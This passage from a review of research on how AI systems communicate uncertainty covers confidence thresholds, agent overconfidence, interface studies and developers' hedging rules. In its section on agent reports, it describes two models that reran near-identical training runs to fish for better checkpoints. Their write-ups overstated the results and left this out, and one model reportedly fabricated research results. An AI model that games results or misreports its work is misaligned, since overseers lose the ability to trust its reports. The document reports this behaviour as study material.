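where m is the type of wording (booster, moderate marker, hedge or none) and P(m) is how often the model uses it. The published figure leaves out P(m) and every type except boosters, so it can't show whether Japanese users accept more wrong answers overall. Part of the difference between languages also comes from accuracy, since GPT-4o answered 81% of the questions correctly in English and 76% to 78% in the other languages.

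Reliance rates also vary between groups of readers. These bilingual participants relied on English boosters 66% of the time, while Zhou and colleagues' participants did so nearly 90% of the time in a very similar task. The comparison between Japanese and English hedges is more reliable because the same people judged both. It suggests that a developer who tests hedges only on English readers, then translates them literally into Japanese, will overestimate how cautious the translations make Japanese readers.

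## Risks and interface choices in applications

In the experiments on sentence wording, a person read each answer and could take the hedge into account. In many applications, however, software accepts the answer before anyone sees it, or an agent acts on it and reports back only after finishing the task. A confidence phrase can then mislead in ways that have little to do with how readers interpret it.

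### Accepting every answer above a threshold

The simplest way to automate decisions with stated confidence is to accept every answer at or above a threshold and send the rest to a person. In the earlier 100-answer example, the model stated 90% confidence for 60 answers and got 18 of them wrong. Software with a 90% threshold would accept all 18 wrong answers, when only 6 would be expected if the stated confidence were accurate.

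The people who review the rejected answers won't notice the extra errors among the accepted ones, because they only see answers with lower confidence. They would have to sample the accepted answers too. A random sample of 20 would contain six errors on average, instead of the expected two.

A high threshold doesn't guarantee safety in law either, as GPT-6 Luna showed in the earlier pilot study by confidently choosing wrong court rulings.

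Developers face the same problem with code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 100 difficult software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Another agent running on the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the probability that it worked. The three models solved 28% of the tasks on average, but the reviewing agents gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of working.

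Suppose a company automatically accepts any patch that the reviewer gives at least a 70% chance of working. Out of 100 patches, about 72 fail, and 52 of those would be accepted. Even if all 28 working patches were accepted too, only 35% of the accepted patches would work. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs first reduced the share of failed patches with estimates that high to 45%, which would raise the 35% to about 46% at best. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

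Recalibration would correct the confidence estimates, but it would not make an acceptance threshold useful. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a fitted correction reduced the calibration error to 0.01. But the original estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, meaning they barely separated successes from failures. The corrected estimates therefore probably all lie fairly close to the overall success rate of 35%, so a 70% threshold would accept almost nothing.

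### The same warning on every answer

A standard notice that the assistant can make mistakes is true, but it appears under every answer, so it can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. At best, it makes people check answers more often in general.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested such a notice with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Participants saw screenshots of chatbot answers about a travel or service decision and about sleep and fatigue. For half of them, the researchers added source labels and a panel saying that the answer might be incomplete and recommending authoritative sources and professional advice.

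Participants who saw these additions were more inclined to check the answers (4.72 versus 4.41 on a seven-point scale) and found the system slightly less trustworthy (5.20 versus 5.39). They were about as willing as the other participants to follow the advice. When the survey offered expandable source information, 42% of them opened it, compared with 27% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

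Yu and colleagues also report better trust calibration. Their index subtracts people's intention to check an answer from their intention to rely on it, so it would improve just as much if people became warier of good advice. The experiment didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether the panel helps people catch errors. The source labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and some of the effect may come from them rather than the warning. People who see the same panel every day may well stop reading it.

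### From single steps to a whole task

An agent might look up the museum's opening hours in Ghent and then choose a train. If it is right 90% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets both right 81% of the time. But the errors may have a common cause, such as a misread date. Lin and colleagues, in their survey of uncertainty in agents, give the formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂:

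P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two successes. If ρ is 0.5, the probability that the trip succeeds is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 85.5%.

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that the confidence in each step may reveal little about whether the whole task will succeed. Suppose the same toss decides two steps, and each succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated for both. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task always fails. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in either case.

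Small risks also add up. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each of 20 independent steps has only a 36% chance of finishing without an error. In ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, errors tended to occur in the same runs, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the chance of an error-free run. This clustering can't explain why an agent is overconfident about whole tasks, and a more likely cause is that it is overconfident about the individual steps.

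The multiplication also assumes that the agent can't recover from a failed step, when in practice it can often retry. Two runs with the same chance of failure may also need very different supervision, depending on whether their mistakes can be undone. An agent can easily close a file it opened by mistake, but it can't take back an email to the wrong person.

### What agents' confidence predicts

Because confidence in the individual steps isn't enough, researchers have measured confidence in the whole task directly. Kaddour and colleagues asked for a confidence estimate before the work started, at three points during it, and after it was finished. The table compares the first and last estimates.

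| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate, finished patch | AUROC before starting | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, review looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and none of the estimates separated good patches from bad ones well. Estimates made before the work started did slightly better than those from an ordinary review of the finished patch. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer.

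The estimates made during the work fell as it progressed. Claude's averaged 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, then rose to 61% for the finished patch. The estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs, so software that stopped an agent when its confidence dropped would have stopped many successful runs. The jump at the end may mean the reviewer was mainly reacting to whether the patch looked complete.

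In these tests, a separate agent judged the work. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares stated confidence at the final step of a run with its average over the first 70%. Confidence rose by 15 points in correct runs and fell by 6 in incorrect ones, and this late split appeared in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The change could help someone decide whether to accept the result, but it comes too late to stop a failing run early.

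Other measures of confidence have their own problems with agents. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared three kinds on 478 tasks in which five models used tools over several turns:

- Token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined the turns. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom support tasks, one such score had an AUROC of 0.23 when it used only the first turn and 0.73 when it averaged all of them.
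- Asking the model to judge its own run was the best cheap method in most settings.
- Repeating the task three times and comparing the runs was often the best method overall, especially when the comparison used the outcome or the set of actions taken.

None of these worked reliably for every model and type of task. Repeating a task is also much easier in a simulation than in real life, where running it three more times could mean buying extra train tickets.

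### Summaries and reports that leave out the doubt

A summary can turn "a small trial suggests that the drug may shorten recovery" into "the drug shortens recovery". Checking the summarizing model's confidence may not catch this. The model could produce the same sentence every time, with high confidence that the article is about faster recovery, even though the researchers are unsure that the drug works. The change matters because readers rely on plain answers far more than on hedged ones.

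Legal documents can also hide doubt. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted fictitious court decisions generated by an AI system. A judge who reads a citation in a filing normally assumes that a lawyer has looked up the case, so an unchecked answer gains credibility when a lawyer copies it from a chat into a brief.

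An agent's final report is also a summary, often of work that nobody watched. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. The goal was to match the improvement from a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method didn't help.

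Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look good. If the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will be about 1.2 points above the average without any real improvement. The transcripts show that both models recognized this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing and for some of the metrics, and Sol's report did not mention its own reruns.

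The reports also described the methods in detail without making clear that these methods had little effect or built on existing work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer would have had to compare them with the record of the runs, not just check each sentence for accuracy. According to the trade publication R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges that in some cases the model fabricated research results outright.

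Human reviewers can also be overconfident about coding agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with coding agents on tasks that contained hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to resolve the defect (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent much more time on the tasks where they resolved it, so little time spent on a task may be a better warning sign than low confidence.

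### Words, reasoning steps or the whole answer

A single hedge or score can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. An interface can instead mark individual words or score each claim separately. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these options in an experiment with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions. GPT-4o-mini answered half of the questions correctly and half incorrectly. Participants could follow links or search the web before choosing an answer.

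One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each supporting or opposing argument, and a fourth saw doubtful words shaded in red. Both types of score came from the model's own statements, and the shading came from token probabilities. For example, if a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.6, and the interface shows an uncertainty of 40%.

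| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when model was right | Agreed when model was wrong | Correct final answers | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Marking words raised overall agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so accuracy didn't improve. This may be because a few red words make the rest of the answer look verified. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about phrasing, so the marking may fall on a harmless word and miss a wrong dose.

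The reasoning diagram didn't change agreement, but it made people check outside sources less often. With the diagram, people clicked a link in 31.8% of trials, down from 55.7%, and searched the web in 24.7%, down from 34.2%. The direction of this effect is clearer than its size, because another analysis in the paper gives link-click rates of only 12% and 20% for the same group. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page, but their accuracy was no higher with it than without it.

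The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in how they looked and how the researchers measured uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic because each level needs its own method. The diagram also laid out arguments for and against the answer, which could have discouraged checking even without any scores.

U-Lens is meant to help people act on doubt as well as notice it. Before building it, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight anything uncertain in long AI-written texts. Some highlighted single words or whole passages, and others pointed to relations between sentences. One participant noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 but first detected in 1968. An interface that shades individual words could easily miss such a contradiction.

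U-Lens groups doubtful content into items to inspect and puts the most important first. For each item, it offers information for judging the problem and options for responding. In a test with 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking, it made checking more efficient and less demanding than an interface that only showed confidence cues. This suggests that guidance helps beyond the cues alone. But the study was small, and because U-Lens combines several features, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

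### When users check

Tools for checking a chatbot's answers only help people who use them. Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. A language model classified each user's next message as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?") or challenging it. When users engaged with a checkable claim, they checked or challenged it 28.7% of the time.

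Users responded in much the same way whether or not an answer expressed uncertainty. When it did, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. If users normally checked ten answers for every 100 they accepted, they would check 11 for every 100 after uncertain wording. In technical help, uncertain wording was associated with slightly more checking and fewer challenges.

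These are associations, and models may hedge more on questions that users would have checked anyway. The records also don't show whether users clicked a link or searched elsewhere, so they miss much of the checking that the medical experiments measured.

Answers often sounded better sourced than they were. About 32% invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. A phrase such as "according to the official notice" doesn't give users a link to open. Correcting for the wording detector's mistakes lowers the ratio of answers that invoked an authority to answers with a web address from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. Some platforms also show sources that the saved conversations don't include, so users may have seen more links.

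Whether people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on their prior attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the properties of the answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found this in *The Decision to Verify*, where they gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them, and used a browser extension to record which pages they visited. Some participants always checked, while others never did. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm style.

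In that study, consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, but searching the web did not. People chose how to check, so this doesn't prove that a second chatbot is the better tool. A hedge can help users who never check only by making them doubt the answer.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on how their models should express doubt. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does, and more prominently when an error could be serious. It should indicate which part of the answer is doubtful and avoid generic reminders that it can be wrong. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should have calibrated uncertainty and should not convey more or less confidence than it has.

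OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules can lead to different answers. If a model is 80% sure of a detail that makes no difference to the user, OpenAI's rule allows the model to state it plainly, but a plain statement could convey too much confidence under Anthropic's rule.

The Model Spec also ranks outcomes, using the order Fein and colleagues proposed for reward models, with abstention added in the middle. A ranking alone doesn't determine when to hedge. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that right answers score 1 point if stated confidently and 0.8 if hedged, and wrong answers score 0 if stated confidently and 0.2 if hedged. If abstaining scores 0.3, hedging is the best choice when the model's confidence is between 17% and 50%. If abstaining scores 0.5, hedging is never better than both alternatives, although the ranking is the same.

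Neither document reports how well models follow these rules. The earlier studies of wording tested parts of the rules and found that models' unprompted wording was often a poor indicator of whether their answers were right. This falls well short of what the rules require, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models in those studies date from 2025 or earlier and may not represent current ones.

Those studies also didn't vary how much an error would matter to the user, which is central to OpenAI's rule. A researcher could test the effect of this by asking a model for the museum's opening hours, both for someone who lives next door and for someone about to buy a train ticket, and comparing how often it hedges.
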